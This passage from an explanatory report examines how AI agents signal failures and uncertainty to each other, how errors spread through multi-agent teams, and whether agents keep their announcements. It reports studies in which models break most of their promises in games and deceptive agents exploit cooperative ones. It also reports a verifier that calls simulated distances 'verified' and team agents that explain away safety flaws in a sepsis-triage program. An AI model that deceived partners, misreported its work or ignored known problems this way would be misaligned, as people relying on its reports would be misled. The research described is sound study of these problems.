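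The cause of an error can also get lost on the way to the user. When a daily digest failed two days in a row, the model provider replied that the free quota had run out. Three layers of software each passed on less of that message, and the user saw only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway".

In the longest failure, a backup didn't work for 60 days because the operating system had denied it access to an external disk. The same restriction blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. So even a measured signal is reliable only if the tool can report that it was unable to measure.

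Wu later found that the system's automatic audits would not have fully prevented any of the first 15 incidents. With the checks added after each incident, the audits would block 13 of the 15 kinds of failure from recurring. The study covers only one system and excludes problems that the tests caught in time, but it suggests that engineers can write reliable triggers mainly for failures they have already seen.

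### Which failures agents can announce

Today, agents can reliably announce failures that a tool or sensor has detected, such as a timeout, a refused login, a failing test or a low battery. They are much less reliable when they have to infer that an answer is wrong or that an attempt is going badly. Their forecasts partway through a task are the least reliable, and broadcasts of imminent failure would depend on these forecasts.

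Designers can move some failures from the second group to the first. Software around the agent can check whether a tool's reply contains the requested value and, if it doesn't, replace the "success" with an error before the model sees it. It can also count the files the agent opened and add "31 of 40 files read" to the report. Observable facts, rather than the sender's opinion, would then trigger the signal, as they do for a car's breakdown message.

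A few forecasts could use the same approach. Software can measure how quickly an agent is using up its budget, its time limit or the amount of text its model can process at once, and send a warning before any of them runs out. Like a falling voltage, these can be measured without judging the quality of the work, so the warnings won't show that an agent with plenty of time and money is building the wrong thing.

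## Whether other agents make good use of a warning

A warning helps only if the agent that receives it acts differently as a result, and language-model agents often don't. Doubts tend to get lost when one agent passes its work to the next, and each agent in a team may leave a problem to the others.

### How an error travels down a chain

Suppose four agents prepare a delivery quote. The first looks up the weight of a part, the second picks a van, the third plans the route and the fourth writes to the customer. If the weight is wrong, the van may be too small, and the quote will be wrong even if the other three agents make no mistakes.

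Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, give a formula for the risk of a wrong output at each step:

**risk = 1 − (1 − own error) × (1 − acceptance × inherited risk)**

- Own error is the chance that the agent makes a mistake itself.
- Inherited risk is the chance that its input is wrong.
- Acceptance is the chance that it uses a wrong input instead of challenging it.

If each agent in a chain makes its own mistakes 5 per cent of the time and accepts a wrong input 90 per cent of the time, the risk of a wrong output rises from 5 per cent after the first agent to 9, 13 and 16 per cent after the second, third and fourth.

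Suppose the weight comes from an old catalogue and has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong. The table shows the effect a warning could have if it cut one agent's acceptance from 90 to 20 per cent.

| | Weight | Van | Route | Quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent reacts to a warning | 40% | 39% | 39% | 38% |
| The van agent checks its input | 40% | 13% | 16% | 18% |
| Only the quote agent checks its input | 40% | 39% | 39% | 12% |

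The late check gives the lowest risk because no agent can add a mistake afterwards. But by then two agents have planned around the wrong weight, and they may have to start again. The formula also assumes any agent that rejects a wrong input can find the right one, which may be hard for an agent that writes letters.

Liu and colleagues tested the formula on teams of four agents using models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. It improved AUROC by a modest 6 per cent on average over the agents' local confidence scores. The agents had to report their own acceptance, so the method depends partly on self-knowledge, which they often lack.

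### Confidence laundering

Agents usually pass on a result without the doubts behind it. An uncertain judgement can then become a clean-looking output, such as a valid search query or a completed form, which the next agent trusts more than it should. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this "confidence laundering" in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*.

In one example, an agent choosing among three search queries gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 in one case and 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 in another. It sends the same query both times. The receiver may notice that the query looks weak, but it can't tell from the query alone whether the choice was firm or a near tie.

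The software around the agents can also make an outright failure look like a success. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the logs of 58 failed runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents under a lead agent. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the lead agent with an error message. In 25 of those, the script running the experiment then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. The error message clearly signaled the failure, but anyone who read only the output would have thought the job was finished.

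### What to send along with a result

The agent that looked up the weight could add a confidence score ("60 per cent sure"), a written caveat ("this catalogue is from 2019") or a list of alternatives with probabilities ("8 kg, 60 per cent; 12 kg, 40 per cent"). It could also send an internal representation, meaning some of the numbers its language model used to produce the answer.

Shi and colleagues tested how much of an agent's uncertainty comes through in the message it passes to another agent. They had a small model, Qwen-1.5B, answer each question 20 times by searching the web. They counted the model as uncertain if its answers varied a lot. A second program then had to tell from the message whether the model had been uncertain.

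| Message | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.62 | 70% |
| Answer and score | 0.67 | 77% |
| Answer and verbal caveat | 0.79 | 79% |
| Answer and internal representation | 0.87 | 89% |

AUROC is a better measure than accuracy here. The sender was uncertain about 79 per cent of the questions by the researchers' strict threshold. If they used that threshold in this test, a program that always guessed "uncertain" would have been as accurate as one that read the caveats. Knowing a question's difficulty would not have helped either, since the sender was uncertain about 78 per cent of the easy questions and 77 per cent of the hard ones.

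That experiment didn't measure whether the receiver gave better answers. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a larger model, Qwen3-8B. A sender drafted an answer from private evidence, and a receiver without that evidence revised the draft as new public evidence arrived. The drafts were right on 1,548 of 2,306 questions. The table adds up the results from four sets of questions.

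| What the receiver got from the sender | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives with probabilities | 186 | 109 | 1,625 |
| A text summary of the evidence, up to 128 tokens | 255 | 87 | 1,716 |
| Alternatives, probabilities and internal representation | 289 | 86 | 1,751 |

The text summary produced more than four-fifths as much improvement as the internal representation. Probabilities alone were much less useful. With them, the receiver got 242 open-ended questions right, slightly fewer than the 245 in the drafts.

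The internal representation also reduced token use. On a set of yes/no questions, LProp used 578 tokens (short pieces of text) per question, compared with 4,733 for a method that records uncertainty as text and pauses to reflect on it. Across eight combinations of model and question set, LProp used 61 per cent fewer tokens on average than that method. But the other method produces far more text than a 128-token summary, so the saving over a short caveat is probably much smaller.

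Sending internal representations has practical drawbacks. The receiver needs access to the sender's internals, the method has to be refitted for each model, and people can't read the message. Agents from different companies will rarely meet the first two requirements, so a short text that gives the reason for the doubt looks like their best choice.

### How the layout of a team changes the damage

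Engineers often study failures by planting an error on purpose, which they call fault injection. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Spark to Fire* with teams of agents built in six popular toolkits. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a moved data source into the first agent's instructions, then counted how many agents came to rely on it, excluding those that mentioned it only to reject it.

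In five of the six toolkits, every agent ended up relying on the notice. Some of these teams had a reviewer or a tester, which didn't stop it. The layout of the team affected how the error spread:

- **Chain:** The error moved along one agent at a time.
- **Star:** It jumped to all the workers once the central agent had accepted it.
- **Mesh, where agents broadcast to each other:** It reached nearly everyone within three steps.

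Xie and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model to the spread of the error. In a mesh, one message from a misled agent had an estimated 37 per cent chance of misleading its receiver, compared with 92 per cent in a chain. The error still spread fast in a mesh because agents heard it repeatedly. One message from each of three misled peers would raise the chance to 75 per cent (1 − 0.63³). In all layouts, the estimated chance that a misled agent dropped the error in a given round was 2.5 per cent or less.

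In a star, an error planted in the central agent reached the whole team in both toolkits tested, while one planted in a worker reached 16 per cent of the team in one toolkit and 10 per cent in the other. A coordinator can therefore contain a worker's mistake, but its own mistakes spread to every agent. This is a reason to let workers report their failures to the coordinator alone, and to have the coordinator broadcast its own.

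The experiment probably overstates how easily ordinary errors spread, because agents give their instructions more weight than a message from a peer. A plain false claim inserted as an ordinary message seldom took hold in most toolkits. In LangChain, one of the chains, it reached the final result in at most 3.3 per cent of runs.

Xie and colleagues also report that late corrections come after more contaminated work, with an average of 1.0 rounds before a correction at step 2 and 3.9 before one at step 6. This only counts work done before the correction, so it doesn't show that agents are less willing to accept a late one.

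### Warnings that no agent acts on

Wang and colleagues also traced how errors developed in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The typical error entered 18 per cent of the way through a run, which left plenty of time to catch it. In 68 runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but agents acted on this evidence in only 7. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

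In 14 runs, an agent gave only a vague warning, such as "please verify", and no other agent followed it up. In another 29 runs, an agent or a tool explicitly flagged a problem. Agents responded in some way in 34 runs, usually by trying again or changing the plan, but they never fully removed the error. Typically, a lead agent noticed that the team was repeating the same steps and changed the next one, but kept the mistaken belief that had caused the repetition.

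The sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out any run in which a warning prevented failure. A language model did the classification, without a systematic human check. The study is therefore better evidence of how warnings fail than of how often they fail.

### Diffusion of responsibility in teams

People are less likely to step in during an emergency when others are present, because each can leave it to someone else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in teams of language-model agents. They compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers who couldn't message each other. They used five Anthropic models and ran most setups about 30 times per model.

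In the main task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and it had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the first target. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the others, the average would be at least $1,445.

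Teams sacrificed more of the safety goal than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the other models. A model's general ability therefore doesn't predict how safely it will work in a team.

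Srinivasan and colleagues then had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams tested less and found problems less often. When they did find one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. The table shows how much several arrangements improved on the basic team in the sepsis task, and how much of the improvement came from more testing, discovery and fixing.

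| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught | Share due to testing, discovery and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 points | 62% |

The specification hardly changed how often agents tested the program, but it seems to have made each programmer more cautious. The specification alone helped only some models, and the combination was the most reliable.

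The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap. Neither did requiring programmers to report any concern to the manager, who would decide what to do. Having agents review each other's work didn't close it either, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

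This is a problem whether agents warn all their teammates or report to a coordinator. Neither message helps much unless some agent has the job of looking for the problem and the power to fix it. However, the evidence comes only from Anthropic's models, and these behaviours explained the gap less clearly in the news task.

### Needless stops, herding and ignored warnings

The sepsis score rewards caution, because a program that treated every patient would catch every case, at a cost of $4,000 per patient. Warnings between agents can similarly look more useful than they are if nobody counts how often agents stop needlessly.

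Whether warnings save time can depend on how other agents respond to them. In the earlier example, the forecaster with the medium threshold sends 12 true and 49 false warnings in 1,000 tasks. Suppose ten agents rely on it, and each loses 20 minutes to a failure it isn't warned about and 10 minutes when it stops for a warning. If all ten stop for every warning, they lose 6,100 minutes to avoid losing 2,400. If one agent first spends 2 minutes checking each warning, and all ten stop only for real failures, they lose 1,322 minutes, provided the checks are always right.

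Agents can also follow each other into a mistake. Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice as the error in their experiment, so their results suggest how a stale warning could spread. An agent that hears the same warning from three peers may take it as three confirmations, even if all three got it from one source. If each copy included the original sender and time, receivers could count the copies as one warning.

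A receiver may also abandon a correct answer. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that formulas like the one from Liu and colleagues omit this danger because they treat a wrong input only as a source of contamination. Their model learns separate effects for exchanges with correct and incorrect senders, which raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average. It requires the receiver's reply as input, so it can flag an over-reaction but not prevent one.

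In the LProp experiments, Shi and colleagues replaced the internal representation with random noise. The receiver corrected 161 wrong answers but made 191 right ones wrong, so its answers were less accurate overall than the original drafts. A receiver that has learned to rely on a signal may keep reacting to it after it has become meaningless.

Ignoring warnings can be sensible. If a check takes 2 minutes and an undetected failure loses the receiver 20 minutes, checking saves time on average only if more than one warning in ten is true. At the low threshold in the earlier example, 14 per cent were true, so checking was only just worthwhile. None of these experiments varied the share of false warnings, so they don't show whether language-model agents learn to ignore an unreliable sender, as people do.

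### What makes a warning useful

The receiver first has to know what the warning means. "60 per cent" could refer to the weight, the choice of van or the whole quote. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping track of what a doubt is about, whose doubt it is, who will use it and for what decision. The intended use matters because a score good enough for choosing which result to check first may not be reliable enough for stopping a program automatically.

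A warning should also trigger a set response. Xie and colleagues built a filter that compares each claim in a message with claims it has already confirmed. If a claim contradicts them, the filter returns it with the evidence for correction. If a claim is merely unconfirmed, the filter either checks it or forwards it with a label, and doesn't add it to the confirmed record. The label determines what happens next, which a request such as "please verify" does not. The filter kept planted errors out of the final result in at least 89 per cent of runs.

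Finally, a particular agent has to be responsible for responding. In the delivery example, a good warning would be: "The weight of 8 kg comes from a 2019 catalogue and has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong. The van agent must confirm it before booking." Even then, the van agent might not respond. Pilots often respond late or not at all to resolution advisories, even though these have a fixed meaning, a required manoeuvre and a pilot responsible for carrying it out.

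A company that runs all four agents can make the van agent obey such a rule. According to Reid and colleagues, companies that share a platform need to agree on rules, because none of them controls the whole system. On the open internet, agents have no common authority, so a sender can't count on any response to its warning.

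## Whether agents do what they announce

A drone that announces "you go first, I'll wait" can still go first. If sending the announcement takes no resources and no rule enforces it, the receiver can rely on it only when following through is in the sender's interest. Economists call such messages "cheap talk."

### When a costless announcement is believable

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject the view that such messages are worthless, and also the view that they reliably lead to good outcomes. Listeners act on what they hear, so a free message can still affect what the speaker ends up with. A listener can ask three questions about an announced intention:

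- If the sender means to do this, does it want me to believe it?
- If it means to do something else, might it still want me to believe this?
- If it thinks I believe it, will it want to follow through?

An announcement is self-signalling if the sender wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if being believed gives the sender a reason to carry it out.

Suppose drones A and B have to meet to hand over a parcel, and two landing pads are equally good. The payoffs below come from Farrell and Rabin's example of two colleagues who want to eat together. A's payoff comes first.

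| | B: north pad | B: south pad |
|---|---|---|
| A: north pad | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| A: south pad | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both drones guess, they meet half the time. If A announces "north pad" and B believes it, B flies north. A then gets 3 by going north and 0 by going south, so the announcement is self-committing. It is also self-signalling, because a drone that was going south would not want to send B north. Together, these two properties make the announcement self-enforcing.

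Now suppose A and B work for different companies on a joint bid, and each chooses how much effort to put in. This is a prisoner's dilemma, again with Farrell and Rabin's payoffs.

| | B: high effort | B: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| A: high effort | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| A: low effort | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

A promises B high effort. If B makes a high effort, A gets 7 by keeping the promise and 8 by breaking it. If B makes a low effort, A gets 5 by keeping it and 6 by breaking it. A always gains 1 point by breaking the promise, so the promise is not self-committing. It isn't self-signalling either, because A would want B to work hard even if A planned to be lazy. B can work this out and ignore the promise. Both then make a low effort and get 6 each, when they could have got 7 each by making a high effort.

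Some promises are self-committing, meaning that a speaker who is believed would want to keep them, but would also be made by a speaker who doesn't intend to. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who goes after rabbits gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits, while a lone stag hunter gets nothing. "I'll hunt stag" is self-committing, but a rabbit hunter would say it too, because he gets more if the other hunts stag. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that the promise is not credible, while Farrell and Rabin suspect that it would help a good deal. If the speaker keeps the promise with probability p, the listener does better on average by hunting stag only when 9p is more than 8p + 7(1 − p), which means that p must be above 87.5 per cent.

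### How much a sender will reveal about a failure

A failure signal concerns something the sender knows, not something it will choose. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows a number and a receiver who acts on the sender's report, where the two prefer somewhat different actions. They showed that the sender will in effect reveal only a range containing the number, and that reports can be more informative when their interests are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, corrected part of the proof, but the theorem still holds.

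Suppose a courier's agent knows that a delivery will be up to 60 minutes late, with every delay equally likely. The customer's agent wants to plan for the true delay. The courier would like it to plan for 6 minutes less, so that it doesn't look for another courier. Exact figures won't work, because the courier would subtract 6 minutes, the customer would learn to add them back, and the courier would then subtract 12. Two broad messages do work:

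- "Short delay" means 0 to 42 minutes, and the customer plans for 21.
- "Long delay" means 42 to 60 minutes, and the customer plans for 51.

If the true delay is 45 minutes, the courier would like the customer to plan for 39. The customer would plan for 51 after hearing that the delay is long and 21 after hearing that it is short. Since 39 is closer to 51, the courier admits to a long delay, because the only available lie would lower the customer's estimate too far. But if the courier wanted the customer to plan for at least 15 minutes less than the truth, even two messages would fail, and the customer should ignore both.

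Failure signals may work better with a few broad levels than with exact percentages when the sender and receiver have different interests. An exact percentage tells the receiver more if the sender is honest, but it also makes it easy for the sender to distort the estimate slightly.

### Promises that the experimenters assigned

All of this assumes that agents care only about their payoffs. Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than the theory predicts, so language models might also lie less.

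Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six single-round games. They told each model what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then asked for its real choice. They covered every possible combination of announcements for groups of three to five players.

On average, the models broke 56.6 per cent of these promises. Qwen3-30B broke the fewest, at 29 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash the most, at 68 per cent. The researchers also worked out who would gain from each breach if all the other agents did what they had announced.

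| Effect of breaking the promise | How often models did this when they could |
|---|---|
| The model gains and the group is no worse off | 73% |
| The model gains and the group loses | 38% |
| The model doesn't gain, but the group does | 28% |
| Neither gains | 19% |

Many of the breaches in the top row were sensible. In the "weakest link" game, each agent chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice its own. If an agent has announced 5 and hears that another will choose 2, it gets 6 − 10 = −4 by keeping its word and 6 − 4 = 2 by dropping to 2, and nobody else loses anything if it drops. Outside the experiment, such an agent could announce its new plan, but the game had no second round of messages.

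Other breaches were plainly selfish. In the "public goods" game, agents can put 0 to 5 tokens into a pool that benefits everyone, but each keeps more by contributing nothing. In groups of four, four of the nine models broke 82 or 83 per cent of their promises, while Qwen3-30B broke none. The higher rate would be expected from an agent that contributes nothing whatever it has announced, because five of the six possible announcements promise a contribution.

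The average of 56.6 per cent is not an estimate for everyday announcements, because the models hadn't chosen these promises, many of which were foolish, and were told to maximise their own payout. When they broke a promise, most models usually didn't mention it in their reasoning. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models sought payoffs without reflecting, though the prompt asked only for brief reasoning.

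### Announcements that agents wrote themselves

A later experiment by much of the same team removed the main weakness of that design. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played the same six games for 10 rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, took its turn to make a public announcement, heard the others' announcements and then acted. The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five used the same model.

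| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma: the group splits the bill, so ordering an expensive dish pays | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol bar: going out pays only if fewer than half go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the commons: fish stocks collapse if the total catch is too big | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma: one agent must give up a small gain or all lose heavily | 29% | 62% | 66% |
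| Public goods | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest link | 15% | 0% | 25% |

A model's record in one kind of interaction is a poor guide to what it will do in another. Llama has the widest range of any single model, from 10 to 99 per cent. The paper gives the range as 0 to 98.6 per cent "for the same model", but the zero is Claude's and the 98.6 is Llama's.

The weakest link result fits cheap-talk theory well. If everyone announces an effort of 5, each agent earns 5 by keeping its word and only 4 by lowering its effort to 4, so no agent gains by breaking the announcement. Claude kept every announcement in this game and earned the maximum in every round. GPT had the same incentive but averaged only 0.62 points, so the incentive doesn't guarantee coordination.

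Breaking an announcement wasn't always harmful. In the diner's dilemma, Llama's agents announced expensive dishes and then ordered cheap ones, which earned them 2.99 points each. GPT's agents broke their word almost as often but ordered expensive dishes, and earned 2.00.

Across all 18 combinations of model and game, agents broke about 49 per cent of their announcements. In about 79 per cent of those breaches, the agent had already chosen a different action in its private plan. That share was above 96 per cent for GPT and Llama in the diner's dilemma, but under 5 per cent for GPT in the volunteer's dilemma, where it mostly changed its plan after hearing from the other agents. The planning prompt may have encouraged deception, because it had agents state separately what they would do and what they would say.

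Experience made some agents more honest but not more cooperative. Claude's agents broke every announcement in the first round of the diner's dilemma and 6 per cent in the second. They kept ordering expensive dishes and earning 2.00 points, but now they usually announced the order truthfully. Truthful announcements let other agents plan, but they don't remove the conflict of interest.

### When models read announcements differently

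When a single Llama agent played the diner's dilemma with four GPT agents, it tended to order a cheap dish after the others announced that they would. The GPT agents ordered expensive dishes whatever Llama announced. Llama earned 0.82 points a round, while the GPT agents earned 2.37. In a group with four Claude agents, Llama earned 0.02 points a round and the Claude agents earned 2.62.

Hearing more announcements made this worse. When Llama spoke last, its earnings fell to 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents. The gaps lasted all 10 rounds, even though each agent rated the others' trustworthiness after every round and saw its ratings before the next.

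However, in a group of two Llama agents and three GPT agents, the Llama agents did better, earning 4.38 points each compared with 1.53 for the GPT agents. The results depend on the mix of models as well as the game, and testing each model alone would not show this.

To reduce the mismatch between what agents announce and what they do, the protocol could specify whether an announcement is a forecast, an offer or a commitment. Shi and colleagues leave open whether such explicit instructions would end the mismatch. The instructions would help an agent that misunderstands what the others mean, but not one whose partners have decided to mislead it.

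### Whether a message can excuse an accident

An agent may also break a promise by accident, for example if a server outage prevents it from delivering a file. Explaining the failure could preserve its partner's trust, but a dishonest agent can send the same explanation.

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studied whether agents do what they announce, using a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. The software reversed each agent's choice 10 per cent of the time, and the agent's partner couldn't tell an accident from a deliberate move. Each agent had instructions to be neutral, benevolent or deceptive.

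Messages helped honest agents recover. In one game without messages, a single selfish move between neutral agents led to rounds of badly timed retaliation, and by round 20 both had given up on cooperation. In a game with messages, the agents stopped cooperating in rounds 16 and 17, told each other they wanted to cooperate, and did so again in round 18. The chance that a neutral agent returned to cooperation after both had acted selfishly rose from 9 per cent without messages to 22 per cent with them. That figure covers deliberate selfish moves as well as accidents, so it doesn't show whether the explanation or the promise to do better made the difference.

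Deceptive agents used messages to hide their intentions. They broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate, compared with about 1 per cent for neutral agents. Their partners could refuse to cooperate in response, so the deceptive agents gained little by lying.

In a second game, the partners had no such defence. Four agents shared an orchard, and each could either harvest apples or clean up pollution for everyone's benefit. One deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.1 points a round when the agents could send messages and 3.8 when they couldn't. In 43 per cent of the rounds in which it harvested, it had promised to clean, and the others cleaned more and earned less. They couldn't punish it without letting the orchard decline for everyone.

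All of these agents used Gemma 3 12B, a small model from 2025, and the deceptive ones were following instructions to deceive. The experiment therefore shows what messages can do for honest and dishonest agents, but it doesn't measure how common each kind is.

A receiver that knows the usual accident rate can accept excuses up to a limit. If accidents happen in 10 per cent of rounds, an agent that always means to cooperate will have about three in a 30-round game, and seven or more in fewer than 3 per cent of games. A receiver that stops accepting excuses at the seventh will therefore rarely punish an honest agent, though a liar can still breach six times without being punished. Where the receiver can check evidence for itself, such as a server log, that is better than relying on a limit.

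### Penalties, reputation and binding commitments

A penalty can make a promise self-committing. In the joint bid, breaking a promise of high effort gains 1 point, so a certain fine of more than 1 would be enough. But suppose a platform notices half of all breaches and wrongly flags a tenth of kept promises. The fine then works only if

**(0.5 − 0.1) × fine > 1**

The fine has to be more than 2.5 points, and mistakes will then take at least 0.25 points a round from an honest agent.

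*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) designs penalties for language-model sellers in online marketplaces. It points out that a platform sees noisy and biased complaints instead of the truth. The sellers also respond to the wording of their prompts, so a fine that would deter a rational seller may not affect them.

Fines can also make agents less forthcoming. If an agent is fined for a wrong forecast of failure but not for silence, it will stay silent, or it may become vague. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, found that agents with a secret hostile role in a social game mostly misled others with hedged statements and seldom lied outright. Scoring forecasts over many cases, as Hathidara did in training, is fairer than fining an agent for each miss.

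*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several other remedies using six models and four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In the table, 0 per cent is the result if everyone acts selfishly and 100 per cent is the result if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 7% |
| Reputation: agents change partners and see each new partner's record | 32% |
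| Reputation, with the records of the partner's past partners as well | 23% |
| Repetition: the same agents meet again and again | 59% |
| Mediation: agents can let a third party choose for them under published rules | 70% |
| Contracts: agents agree on payments that depend on what each does | 80% |

The study measured cooperation, not whether agents did what they announced, but agents have the same incentive to defect in both cases. Reputation worked badly because the models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with newcomers that had no record. More information about past partners made the results slightly worse.

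Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users gradually switching to the models that earned the most. Repetition, mediation and contracts then all reached at least 99 per cent, while without a remedy the result fell to 2 per cent. Some of the difference between these three remedies may therefore disappear as weaker models drop out of use.

Contracts work by changing the payoffs. Suppose the two bidders agree that whoever makes a low effort must give 2 points to the other. High effort now gives an agent 7 points whatever its partner does, and low effort gives it 6, so both will work hard. This requires someone who can observe effort and transfer the points, which *CoopEval* assumes.

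A deposit has the same effect, but the agent pays before the work begins. Paying first matters for software agents because an operator can shut down one that owes money and start another under a new name. Evidence on deposits is scarce, although *M3-BENCH* (2026), which tests agents' social behaviour, includes a task in which agents choose whether to cooperate or breach after money has gone into escrow.

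In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents write their own contracts. Two agents cross a board by paying for each square with a coloured chip, and each may need the other's colour. In one version, an agent can promise to pay for its partner's later moves and then refuse. In another, the two negotiate a contract, and software transfers the chips automatically. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts can improve cooperation more than ordinary trading does.

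Their strictest rule would work badly for agents that are prone to failure. If an agent runs out of the chips it owes, its score immediately drops to zero, even if it meant to pay. A contract for real work could set a smaller penalty for a breach that the agent reports early. The courier's agent would then have a reason to send a failure signal as soon as it expected a delay.

### Why two aircraft differ from two bargainers

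The units on two converging aircraft can rely on each other's announcements without these remedies, because both aircraft lose in a collision. The announcement "I'm climbing" is therefore self-signalling and self-committing, like "north pad". Bargaining agents differ because a seller can profit by falsely announcing "I'm about to sell to someone else" if the buyer believes it and pays more.

Many encounters between agents combine the two situations. Suppose two delivery drones from rival companies approach the same landing pad. Landing first is worth 2 points and landing second is worth 1, but both get nothing if they both go or both wait. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, showed that cheap talk can't fully coordinate players in games of this kind if their interests conflict even slightly.

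Announcements reduce clashes in the landing pad example. If the drones choose separately and neither has a better claim, the balanced strategy is for each to go first two-thirds of the time. They then avoid a clash in 44 per cent of cases. Suppose instead that both make an announcement at the same moment, follow the announcements if they fit together, and otherwise choose as before. Each drone will then announce "I'm going first" 80 per cent of the time. The announcements fit together in 32 per cent of cases, and the drones avoid a clash by chance in 44 per cent of the rest, so they avoid one in 62 per cent of cases overall.

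A fixed rule, like the one TCAS uses to break ties, would settle all of them. The drones' owners could agree on such a rule in advance, as long as neither could rig it to win every time.

Aircraft still depart from what they announce, but for other reasons. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew was obeying a controller, not trying to mislead the Boeing. A clear rule about which instruction takes priority might have prevented that, but a fine would not have. Bargaining agents can follow every instruction and still not do what they announced, because their owners told them to get the best deal.

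## Forged and manipulated signals

A bargaining agent that breaks its word made the announcement itself, but on an open radio channel or network, a stranger can send a message in another agent's name or report a hazard that isn't there. Engineers call this spoofing. Before relying on a warning, a receiver needs to know who sent it, whether anyone has altered it, and whether it is true.

A receiver can answer the first two questions by checking a digital signature. The sender's software combines the message with a secret key to produce the signature, a long number that anyone can check with the matching public key. The check fails if even one digit of the message has changed, and only the holder of the secret key can produce a new signature that passes. A certificate from a trusted authority links the public key to its owner.

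The signature doesn't show that the message is true. If the stranded car's faulty satellite receiver places it 200 metres down the road, the car signs the wrong position and the signature still passes every check. False satellite signals can cause the same error in a working receiver. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026), a post from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that such signals confused air traffic controllers around Dallas in 2022 and delayed more than 230 departures.

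The table compares three kinds of message in this respect. An agent card is a file in which a software agent describes itself to others.

| Message | Proof of who sent it | Protection against changes | Evidence that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS message | None | Check bits catch accidental errors but not forgery | TCAS measures distance itself but takes the altitude from the other aircraft's reply |
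| DENM | A certificate shows that a genuine car sent it, but not which one | Signature | The car's sensors and the triggering conditions |
| Signed agent card | A signature identifies the publisher | Signature | None |

### False aircraft on a TCAS display

TCAS dates from the 1980s, and its designers were concerned with malfunctions, not attackers. Researchers had long suspected that someone could make it react to an aircraft that didn't exist, but their attempts failed, largely because TCAS calculates distance from a radio signal's travel time instead of relying on a reported position.

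In *On a Collision Course*, Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024) overcame this obstacle in a laboratory. They made certified TCAS equipment show false aircraft and issue resolution advisories (RAs) against them. In a separate test, they sent a false command that can stop TCAS from issuing any RAs. Both attacks were easier in the laboratory because no other equipment was using the radio channel. Outside the laboratory, an attacker would need a powerful transmitter within a few kilometres of a fast-moving aircraft. To cause a false RA, the attacker would also have to know the aircraft's position precisely.

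In January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory on both weaknesses. OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for people who work in flight operations, explains the severity scores, which run from 0 to 10:

- **False aircraft: 6.1.** Existing TCAS equipment has no fix.
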